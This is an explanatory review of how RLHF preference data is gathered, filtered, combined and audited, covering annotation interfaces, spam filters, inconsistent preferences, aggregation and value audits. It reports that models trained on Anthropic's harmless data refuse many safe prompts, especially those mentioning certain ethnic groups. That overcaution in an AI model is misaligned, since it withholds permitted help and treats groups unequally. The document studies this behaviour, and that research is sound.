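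Correcting for style can also create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers preferred short wrong answers to correct ones.

Style effects can distort the values in a dataset when a value is usually expressed in a particular style. Response B consists mostly of questions and leaves the decision open, so it will usually sound less confident than A. If annotators reward confidence, the data will favour firm intervention over consultation, even if the annotators have no such preference about elderly parents.

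### A display that breaks answers into claims

One remedy is to make answers easier to compare. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) criticizes researchers for often treating the interface as an implementation detail. The screens for InstructGPT and for Anthropic's 2022 data displayed the responses without helping annotators compare them.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an alternative. When an annotator clicks "decompose", their interface shows each response as a list of short claims. It works in three steps:

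1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information, using the original words where possible.
2. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, from 0 to 1. Less relevant claims appear in paler grey.
3. The interface draws lines between similar claims in the two responses and labels each line with a keyword.

Hovering over a claim highlights the corresponding ones, and the full text remains available.

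The researchers tested DxHF with 160 people, who each made five comparisons with it and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a gain of 4.7 points. The gain was 6.4 points when the researchers excluded answers given with complete certainty. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF, and some participants found the extra information distracting on simple questions.

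"Accuracy" here means agreement with the choice recorded in Anthropic's data. Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with its annotators, so someone who disagrees with the record isn't necessarily wrong. The test also used only ten pairs of responses. A follow-up with 36 people tested versions with features removed. Accuracy was 66.7% for the full version and 65.7% without the links between claims, a difference of one answer out of 108.

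DxHF probably favours values that fit into a single claim. Response B might become "ask him how driving has felt lately" and "book a driving assessment together". This keeps both pieces of advice, but much of the response's gentleness comes from its tone and the order of its points. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the design is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that users might not read the text as a whole.

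The relevance score is also partly a value judgment. The user asked what to say to their father, so a sentence about the danger to other drivers might count as less relevant and turn pale grey. An annotator who cares most about those drivers could then overlook it. A list of claims may also favour the response that makes more claims. The researchers couldn't test this because they had excluded pairs that differed in length by more than 30 words.

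Shi and colleagues found that DxHF made people's answers less varied and closer to the consensus, which they count as an advantage. That is true when people disagree because they missed something in the text, but some disagree because they weigh safety and independence differently. In that case, a display that makes their answers more similar may hide a difference that the data should record.

### One added label

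Ai and colleagues changed much less of the screen. They inserted an advertisement into each chatbot answer in 258 conversations at one of four places: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Twelve students and researchers compared every pair of positions, in random order and with ties allowed. They judged one set of pairs with the advertisement unmarked and an otherwise identical set with it marked "Sponsored".

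A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties turned their overall preferences into scores that add up to 1.

| Position of the advertisement | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

People liked the advertisement best late in the answer when the label was absent, and at the end when it was present. Leaving ties aside, these scores imply that the late position would beat the end position 56% of the time without the label and 41% of the time with it.

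In real use, readers may not notice an advertisement without such a label. The annotators already knew it was there, because the questions on their screen referred to "the advertisement" in both conditions. The label may have made the interruption more obvious, or reminded them that they object to advertising in the middle of advice. Either way, a developer who collected only unlabelled comparisons would have concluded that people like advertisements woven into the answer.

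The result held when the researchers split the conversations into random halves, but that doesn't show twelve other people would agree. Seven of the eight AI judges preferred the end position with or without the label, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the change.

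## How answers are checked, filtered and combined

Suppose nine people compare the two responses about the father who drives. Five choose B (ask how driving has felt, book an assessment) and four choose A (take the keys). The developer drops one person who answered too quickly and another whose answers rarely match other people's, and both happen to have chosen B. A now leads by four votes to three. The developer combines the seven remaining answers into one by majority vote, so the dataset records A as chosen.

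These steps have a sensible purpose, because paid annotators sometimes click without reading, but each relies on an assumption about what a bad answer looks like.

### Removing careless annotators

Some checks look at how people work rather than what they think. For their study of gender-related responses, Ali and colleagues recruited only people with an approval rating above 95% on the recruitment site Prolific. They included two questions that stated which answer to select, and excluded people who failed them. They also excluded anyone who finished the 15-minute survey in under 5 minutes, and looked for people who gave the same rating on all five criteria. They removed about 25% of their recruits in total.

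Of these checks, the one for identical ratings is the most likely to remove someone with a real view. Two of the five criteria, toxicity and stereotypical bias, describe faults and the other three describe merits, so someone who strongly agrees with all five probably isn't reading them. Someone who marks all five "neutral" may not be reading them either, or may be undecided.

Developers also remove people because of the answers they gave. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common methods:

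- **Cohen's kappa** measures how often a person agrees with each other annotator, corrected for chance.
- **CrowdTruth** also scores people by agreement, but penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items.
- **MACE** is a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the correct answer and how often they fill one in by habit.

MACE needs each item to have a correct answer. Many safety judgments don't have a clear one, as Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*.

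Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets that still contained known spammers' answers, and found only two among the 22 they considered. DICES-350 contains safety judgments of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people, 19 of whom the dataset's makers had marked as spammers. In the other dataset, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, gave opinions about their working conditions. The researchers ranked everyone by each method and removed the lowest scorers, a few at a time.

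On the crowdworker survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On DICES-350, Cohen's kappa and MACE beat that baseline, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators, and they were most accurate at 2% to 4%. Once any of the methods removed more than about 5%, the average labels drifted away from those of the honest annotators. If a developer who knows that 15% of annotators are spammers used these methods to remove 15%, many of the people removed would be honest.

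The methods fail partly because real spammers are often less random than other annotators. Most spammers were indistinguishable from honest annotators, and the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Suppose most annotators call seven of ten conversations safe and three unsafe. A spammer who clicks "safe" every time agrees with them on seven. An honest annotator with stricter standards, who flags those three and four more, agrees with them on only six. A filter based on simple agreement would remove the strict annotator before the spammer. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, both CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa missed spammers who always gave the most common answer, even though kappa corrects for chance agreement, which should expose them.

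*NUTMEG* (2025) instead estimates a separate correct label for each group of annotators. In simulations, it mostly distinguished a minority's consistent disagreement from spam, but it did less well when an item had few minority annotators.

Removing contested items can have a similar effect to removing annotators. HelpSteer2-Preference excluded samples on which annotators' preferences cancelled out. This probably removed some pairs of responses that differed only trivially, but the same rule would also exclude samples that divided annotators strongly and evenly.

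Readers often can't tell which of these steps shaped a dataset. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (*Who Annotates in NLP?*, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from research papers on language technology. Researchers explained how they had recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. They also often left out how much annotators agreed and how disagreements were settled. They may have done these things without reporting them, but readers can't check whose judgment was used when annotators disagreed.

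### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that careful annotators often have no preference to report, contrary to the assumption behind spam filters. They start from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers to some were close to random. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

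Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds. Each example shows one person's scores for one chatbot response in PRISM, where people scored responses from 1 to 100.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference, only a task that demands an answer | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
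| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or a fault in the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that leaders of insurrections aren't good people: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

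The Kanye West example shows why a constructed preference still contains some information. An annotator could score the neutral reply high because it is balanced or low because it is evasive. This annotator may have cared about both qualities and thought of a different one each time. It is much harder to explain why someone would give "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10 on one occasion and 100 on another.

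The paper raises this problem mainly for questions of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, which annotators may never have considered before. It doesn't claim that all preference data have the problem. People who compare a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one probably do have stable preferences.

To tell the kinds apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency:

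- **Over time:** does the person give the same item a similar score later? If not, the answer may be a non-attitude.
- **Across wordings:** does the score stay similar when the same request or question is phrased differently? If not, the preference may be a constructed one.
- **Across orders:** does the person choose the same response when the two swap places? If not, they may be picking whatever comes first to save effort.
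- **Across items:** does the person take a similar position on different items that involve the same value? If not, they may have no settled position on it.

For scores out of 100, the first test could be calculated like this:

consistency over time = repeated items whose two scores differ by at most 15 ÷ all repeated items

Most datasets can't support these tests because no annotator judges the same item twice. Adding repeats isn't very expensive; in the paper's example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The researchers recommend leaving at least 20 other items between the two showings so that annotators don't simply remember their first answer.

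### What the tests found

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. They found 683, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of those 136 pairs contained the same response, and scoring two different responses differently is not inconsistent. They then narrowed the set to 44 pairs with identical prompts, responses and models, and classified each pair themselves.

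| Kind of answer | Pairs | Share | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | 33.1 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | 22.0 |

The researchers classified all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but none of the pairs about opinions, values or creative tasks. The paper presents this as support for its categories, but the support is weak because the researchers had partly used the type of content to categorize the pairs. PRISM also showed people several responses side by side, so a greeting's score may have depended on the responses next to it.

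Only 4 of the 44 pairs concerned questions of value, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The PRISM analysis is therefore fairly good evidence that people score small talk arbitrarily, but not that they lack preferences about contested moral questions, which would be more worrying for alignment.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), is more relevant to values. In it, US-based annotators rated the harmfulness of English prompts, not responses, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. Up to 100 people had rated both prompts in each pair, which gave 673 comparisons. In 240 of them (35.7%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

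This figure also overstates the inconsistency. One of the researchers had decided in advance that in four of the seven pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For instance, a request for a graphic story about children abusing a cat should be rated higher than a request for a milder story. The paper's detailed results imply that in about 106 of the 240 cases, the person rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researcher expected.

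The other three pairs are a better test because the researcher judged them to be the same request in different words. Across 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the two equally dangerous, but maximising power sounds more like an engineer's goal, and people rated that version 14.9 points lower on average. Some may reasonably have been judging the likely intention behind each request.

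People rarely changed their ratings much when the prompts were plainly harmless. For two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

### Who the consistency filter removes

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. This analysis used a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated or reworded questions at all. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For every person who had rated at least five prompts in a theme, the researchers then calculated:

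inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The researchers treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio of about 1 or more as a sign of weak or unstable ones. Here is an invented example with two annotators and five prompts about self-harm, some from people who want to stay safe and some from people who want instructions:

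| Annotator | Ratings | Variance | Expected variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90, 90, 95, 95, 100 | 14 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Second | 10, 20, 60, 90, 100 | 1,304 | 1,000 | 1.30 |

The first annotator reacts to the topic, while the second distinguishes between the requests. The second might give exactly the same ratings a month later and still score as highly inconsistent on this measure. A filter based on it can therefore remove people for making careful distinctions.

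Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators lean towards permissive judgments. The measure may create part of this pattern, since someone who rates everything in a theme close to 100 has almost no room to vary. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The paper's abstract wrongly describes it as the amount by which filtering shifts the average rating.

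To find out how filtering affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (about 11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts together are 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons instead of showing the effect of filtering alone. Keeping a random half of the annotators would probably also change some verdicts, so the experiment would need that comparison to isolate the effect of consistency.

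Even at 11%, the choice of annotators clearly affects which prompts count as harmful. The filtered verdicts are not clearly better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models. Their statistics also suggest that removing annotators is a poor remedy for inconsistency, which varied far more between themes than between annotators (a variance of 0.036 against 0.008). Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

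Filtering by repeated questions would be fairer than filtering by variance, but it could still remove ambivalent people with real views. Someone whose father is losing his memory might choose A after reading about a crash and B after a good afternoon with him. This person may have thought harder about the question than other annotators. Flanigan and Si would call this person conflicted, and the inconsistency comes from caring about both safety and independence. Removing such people gives annotators who see only one side more influence on the model.

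The four categories allow this person's answers to be kept, since Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes but not constructed or unsettled preferences. But they acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores, so a filter based on scores can't reliably remove one and keep the other. A developer who has repeated answers could keep them all instead. As the paper notes, someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts can reasonably count as having a weak preference for A.

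### Different readings of "helpful"

An annotator can also pass every consistency test and still be answering a different question from everyone else. Suppose one annotator takes "helpful" to mean that a response tells the user what to do, and chooses A. Another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and chooses B. Both will choose the same response again if the developer repeats the question a month later, swaps the order of the responses or rephrases the question slightly. They will also be consistent across prompts, because each applies the same reading throughout. The dataset then seems to contain a firm disagreement about how to treat the father, even if both annotators want the same thing for him.

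Psychologists who design tests call this a failure of measurement invariance, which means that a question doesn't measure the same thing in everyone who answers it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest three ways to detect it. Researchers can look for questions that two groups answer differently even though they respond alike to other questions about the same quality. They can use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to vary together, to check whether each group shows the same pattern. They can also ask annotators in interviews what they took the words to mean.

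The right response to a disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. A developer might train a model that adapts to different users if the annotators hold different values, but should rewrite the question if they read it differently. In the second case, adapting the model would preserve the misunderstanding, and filtering by agreement would remove the annotators with the less common reading.

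In practice the two causes overlap, since people may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they think support matters most. Separate ratings for clarity and kindness would at least show whether annotators disagree about the responses or only about which quality matters more.

### Combining several people's answers

After filtering, a developer with several answers to the same item must decide how to combine them. Suppose five annotators remain, and three choose A and two choose B. If the developer trains on all five answers, the Bradley-Terry model fits them best when A's score is higher than B's by ln(3/2), or about 0.41, and it predicts that people will choose A 60% of the time. If the developer takes a majority vote instead, the record is the same as if all five had chosen A.

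Ali and colleagues tested how such choices affect trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-response pairs, with an average of 3.1 people rating each pair.

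People disagreed in 85.3% of cases. This counts any difference, even between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it sounds more dramatic than it is. Three people picking randomly from five options would differ 96% of the time. Some of the disagreement varied with who was answering, so it wasn't all noise. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. When a participant rated a response emotionally aware, they also rated it toxic 20.8% of the time.

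The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings, which they combined using five methods. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change after training for each method, and how the method would treat an item that three people rated 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity.

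| Method | What remains of 2, 2 and 5 | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 2, 2 and 5 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 3 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 2 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | 2 or 5 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | Nothing | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while majority voting reduced it by 0.158, a difference of 0.084 on the toxicity scale. The paper's headline figure, a 53% advantage for preserving disagreement, is that difference as a percentage of the reduction from majority voting.

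Some of this advantage may come from having more data, because keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as keeping one per item. Only about 15% of items had unanimous ratings, so it isn't surprising that training on those alone achieved so little.

Averaging is the most informative comparison because, like majority voting, it leaves one label per item, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. It doesn't preserve disagreement, since ratings of 2, 2 and 5 leave the same record as three ratings of 3. But the 5 does raise the average, whereas a majority vote would ignore it. The experiment therefore supports giving minority ratings some weight more clearly than it supports keeping a record of who disagreed.

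The outcome measure also limits what these results show about values. The researchers treated lower toxicity as better and used GPT-4o-mini to judge toxicity. Its judgments matched those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. The researchers did not ask the people in the minority whether the resulting model reflected their views. An annotator who thought the others were too quick to call blunt language toxic could be worse off with the model that scored best.

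Ali and colleagues also compared rating scales. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, on three-point ratings by 0.225 and on binary ratings by 0.198, so the reduction was 22% larger with the five-point scale than with the binary one. But every participant had used the five-point scale. The researchers made the coarser versions afterwards by merging answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", and they dropped neutral answers from the binary version. The experiment therefore shows what developers lose when they simplify existing ratings, but not how people would answer if they had only two options, because someone who would have marked "neutral" would have to pick a side. They recommend collecting ratings directly on each scale.

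When the researchers trained models on separate groups' ratings, models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic outputs than models trained on men's, with a difference of 0.035. The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was more than twice as large, so a processing decision that developers might regard as purely technical had a larger effect than switching between men's and women's ratings.

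### From several scores to one label

Binarisation can discard information even when the only annotator is a machine. For the open dataset *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored each response on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and wrote critiques. The popular binarised version keeps only the highest-scoring response to each prompt and, as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes, one chosen at random from the other three. A response that GPT-4 scored almost as highly as the winner therefore has a one in three chance of being recorded as the rejected response.

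*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) examined which values these labels favour by re-scoring 500 random pairs with three automated scorers. The table shows how often each scorer gave the higher score to the "chosen" response.

| Scorer | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model trained without UltraFeedback | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, a general reward model | 74.6% |
| The part of ArmoRM that scores safety | 45.2% |

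The safety scorer agreed with the labels slightly less often than chance (p = 0.033). The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal standard of quality.

The difference between the scorers is large, but the safety result is only 24 pairs short of an even split. Many everyday prompts raise no safety issue, and their safety scores may reflect little more than chance or style. The labels may therefore be mostly unrelated to safety rather than opposed to it.

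Binarisation probably isn't the main cause either. Safety was not one of the four qualities GPT-4 scored, so a developer who kept all four scores would still have no direct rating of it. The labels also can't show how *people* would trade helpfulness against safety, because GPT-4 produced all the original ratings. A model trained on them learns a trade-off that reflects partly GPT-4's judgment and partly the choice of which four qualities to score.

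## Which values audits have found in preference datasets

The researchers who re-scored UltraFeedback's pairs for safety were auditing it, trying to work out from the finished data which values the labels favour. Others have audited preference data on a larger scale, in four main ways. They read a sample and code each item against a list of values, or train a classifier on such codes and run it over the rest. They also have a language model propose rules that would explain the recorded choices and keep the rules that predict those choices best, or use an algorithm to find how paired responses differ and then check which differences predict the choices.

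Researchers can code or classify a dataset without looking at which response people chose, but this limits what they can learn about anyone's values.

### Topics that look like values

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value". They narrowed more than 2,300 articles to 120, identified one dominant value in each and grouped these values into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. On 200 conversations that all five coded, their agreement was 0.85 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

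They used the codes to train a classifier and judged its labels correct for 84% of a sample of 500. They ran it on all of Anthropic's data, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons (pairs of answers to questions) and Alpaca GPT-4 (instructions with answers by GPT-4). The table shows the two most common categories and the rarest in the hand-coded sample.

| Category | Anthropic, hand-coded sample | Anthropic, chosen | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
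|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

In the hand-coded sample, the other four categories were duty and accountability (9.5%), civility and tolerance (7.6%), empathy and helpfulness (6.1%) and well-being and peace (5.9%). Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets lean towards useful information and away from "prosocial" values.

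But the columns for chosen and rejected conversations are almost identical. If annotators had favoured justice, it should appear more often in the conversations they chose. A simple explanation is that the classifier read only the first 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), while the two conversations in a pair differ only in the last response. In a long conversation, the classifier never reached the part that annotators were choosing between. Opposite shifts in different pairs could also cancel out in the totals, though that explanation is more complicated. The other two datasets can't show what people favoured either, because the researchers classified only the first WebGPT answer, whether or not anyone preferred it, and Alpaca's single GPT-4 answer.

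The codes also seem to depend more on the user's request than on the assistant's reply. A question about losing ten pounds counts as well-being. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the assistant suggested changing the definition of "woman". Obi and colleagues call this reply unethical, yet they filed the conversation under civility and tolerance. The request about the father who drives would probably get the same code whether the assistant gave reply A (take the keys) or reply B (book an assessment together).

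The audit is better evidence about which subjects come up. The classifier labeled only about 3,000 of Anthropic's 169,000 pairs as raising questions of justice or rights, so a reward model has few examples to learn from. Even this figure is rough, because the share in the hand-coded sample was nearly twice as high, and random sampling can't explain a gap that large.

### Choosing the less bad answer

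Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read the responses that annotators had preferred. They concentrated on the "harmless" part of Anthropic's data, in which annotators tried to provoke the model and then marked the more harmful of two responses. The researchers took a random tenth of these conversations, about 4,200, and sorted the *less* harmful responses into three groups:

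| Preferred "harmless" response | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question, a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

When one response is a slur and the other is a row of punctuation marks, an annotator will sensibly reject the slur, and the dataset will record the punctuation as the chosen response.

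The 11.8% figure is probably too low. Some annotators' provocations were innocuous, such as "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?" The researchers counted a response as acceptable only if the model declined to go along with the provocation, so a friendly answer about soup apparently wouldn't qualify. Also, only one researcher labelled each conversation. Still, innocuous provocations would have to be very common to change the overall picture.

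To see what models learn from these data, Chehbouni and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train three small, old models that had not had extensive safety training. They trained each model separately on the helpful part alone, on the full data, and on the full data minus every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that can look unsafe. Each cell shows the refusal rate for safe prompts, then for unsafe ones.

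| Model | Helpful part only | Full data | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

After training on the full data, all three models learned to refuse unsafe requests, but they also refused many safe ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the responses they counted may be apologies for not understanding, which the models could have learned from the unhelpful responses.

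Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. After training on the full data, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those about "young" people and 20% of those about "older" people.

Many of the annotators' provocations were racist requests, so words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the data, while "young" and "old" appeared more often in the helpful part. The models seem to have learned to associate certain groups with refusal, which could happen even if no annotator was prejudiced. Removing conversations that contained the identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models, which supports this explanation. But it also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, so part of the effect may come from having less safety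 data. Removing the same number of conversations at random would have been a useful control.

### Rules that predict the choices

Constitutional AI starts from written principles and produces labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go the other way and look for principles that would reproduce labels people have already given. Their method has five steps:

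1. A language model sees a pair and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to many pairs and notes which response it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
5. The researchers keep the principles that agree with people's choices most often, net of disagreements, and drop those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs.

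Researchers tested a method for extracting principles from preference data by reversing every label in a human-annotated dataset. A language model using its own judgment agreed with only 34% of the reversed labels. When given the extracted principles, it agreed with 61% on pairs it had not seen. The method can therefore pick up preferences that the model doesn't share, though far from perfectly.

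Findeis and colleagues then tested suspicious-looking principles on about 13,000 comparisons. The table shows how often the response that fit each principle won in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, counting only the pairs where the principle applied.

| Principle: select the response that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| has a numbered list | 62.3% | 71.6% |
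| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% | 49.1% |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 26.1% |
| puts neutrality before information | 40.8% | 58.0% |

People in both datasets favoured length and lists and disliked vagueness. But neutrality usually won in PRISM and usually lost in Chatbot Arena.

These findings don't show that annotators followed the rules. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles only correlate with choices, and that several different sets may fit the same data equally well. They also tried to explain why PRISM participants from one region liked the model Mistral 7B more than other participants did. The extracted principles suggested that the group valued conciseness. That explanation rests on 30 pairs, with no separate data to test it on, and the researchers warn that people could cherry-pick such explanations to make discriminatory claims.

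### Differences that people could and did act on

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a dataset's *measurable* and *expressed* preferences, which an audit can easily confuse. Measurable preferences are the features on which paired responses differ, so that people's choices could reveal something about them. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which response people chose.

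Their method first converts each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists into a few recurring parts, then describes each difference using 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and gives it a description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers check each description on 300 other pairs. They then fit the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices, with this score difference:

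d = constant + b × feature difference + c × length difference

A positive b means that people tend to choose the response with more of the feature, at equal length.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They then had a language model look for the same features across five of the datasets. Several features were popular in one dataset and unpopular in another:

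| Feature | Favoured in | Disfavoured in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | Anthropic's data |
| Informal tone | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing harmful requests | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena |

Many developers mix these datasets and so train on contradictory signals. In Chatbot Arena, refusing lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which people had most clearly preferred the unsafe answer. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a safety test where chance is 25%, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original labels. Reversing the labels is a sensible safety measure, but the altered labels record the developer's policy rather than the users'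 choices.

Responses that stressed environmental sustainability did even worse in Community Alignment, losing 34 points. The examples suggest that annotators rejected them because the environmental content was irrelevant. One user wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the response was a lecture on renting and thrift shops. Another wanted help building a website, and the response began with its environmental impact. The model that wrote the responses had been instructed to vary their values, and it sometimes added one that didn't fit the conversation. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices could still easily learn to penalise sustainability in general.

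The features seem to capture some of what people had in mind. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random. The features predict choices much better in some datasets than in others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, they scored 0.700 in Chatbot Arena, close to the 0.716 of an ordinary reward model. In Anthropic's data they scored 0.587 and the reward model scored 0.789, so the features miss most of what makes those choices predictable.

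### What reward models learned

Another way to audit data is to examine a reward model trained on them. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two versions of an open reward model, one from before and one from after training on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 Turbo marked every conversation for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to the score:

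score = baseline for the pair + sum of the imprints of all features present

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a harmless response had a 30% chance of beating an otherwise identical harmful one before training and an 89% chance afterwards. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The comparisons therefore taught harmlessness, even though Chehbouni and colleagues judged many of the preferred responses harmful. A reward model can learn to favor harmlessness from a harmful preferred response if the rejected one is more harmful.

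After training, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance". GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where it agreed with them both times. The term "alignment resistance" suggests that the model is at fault, but some of the annotators' choices may have been careless, or the two models may interpret "helpful" and "harmless" in a similar way that differs from the annotators' interpretation.

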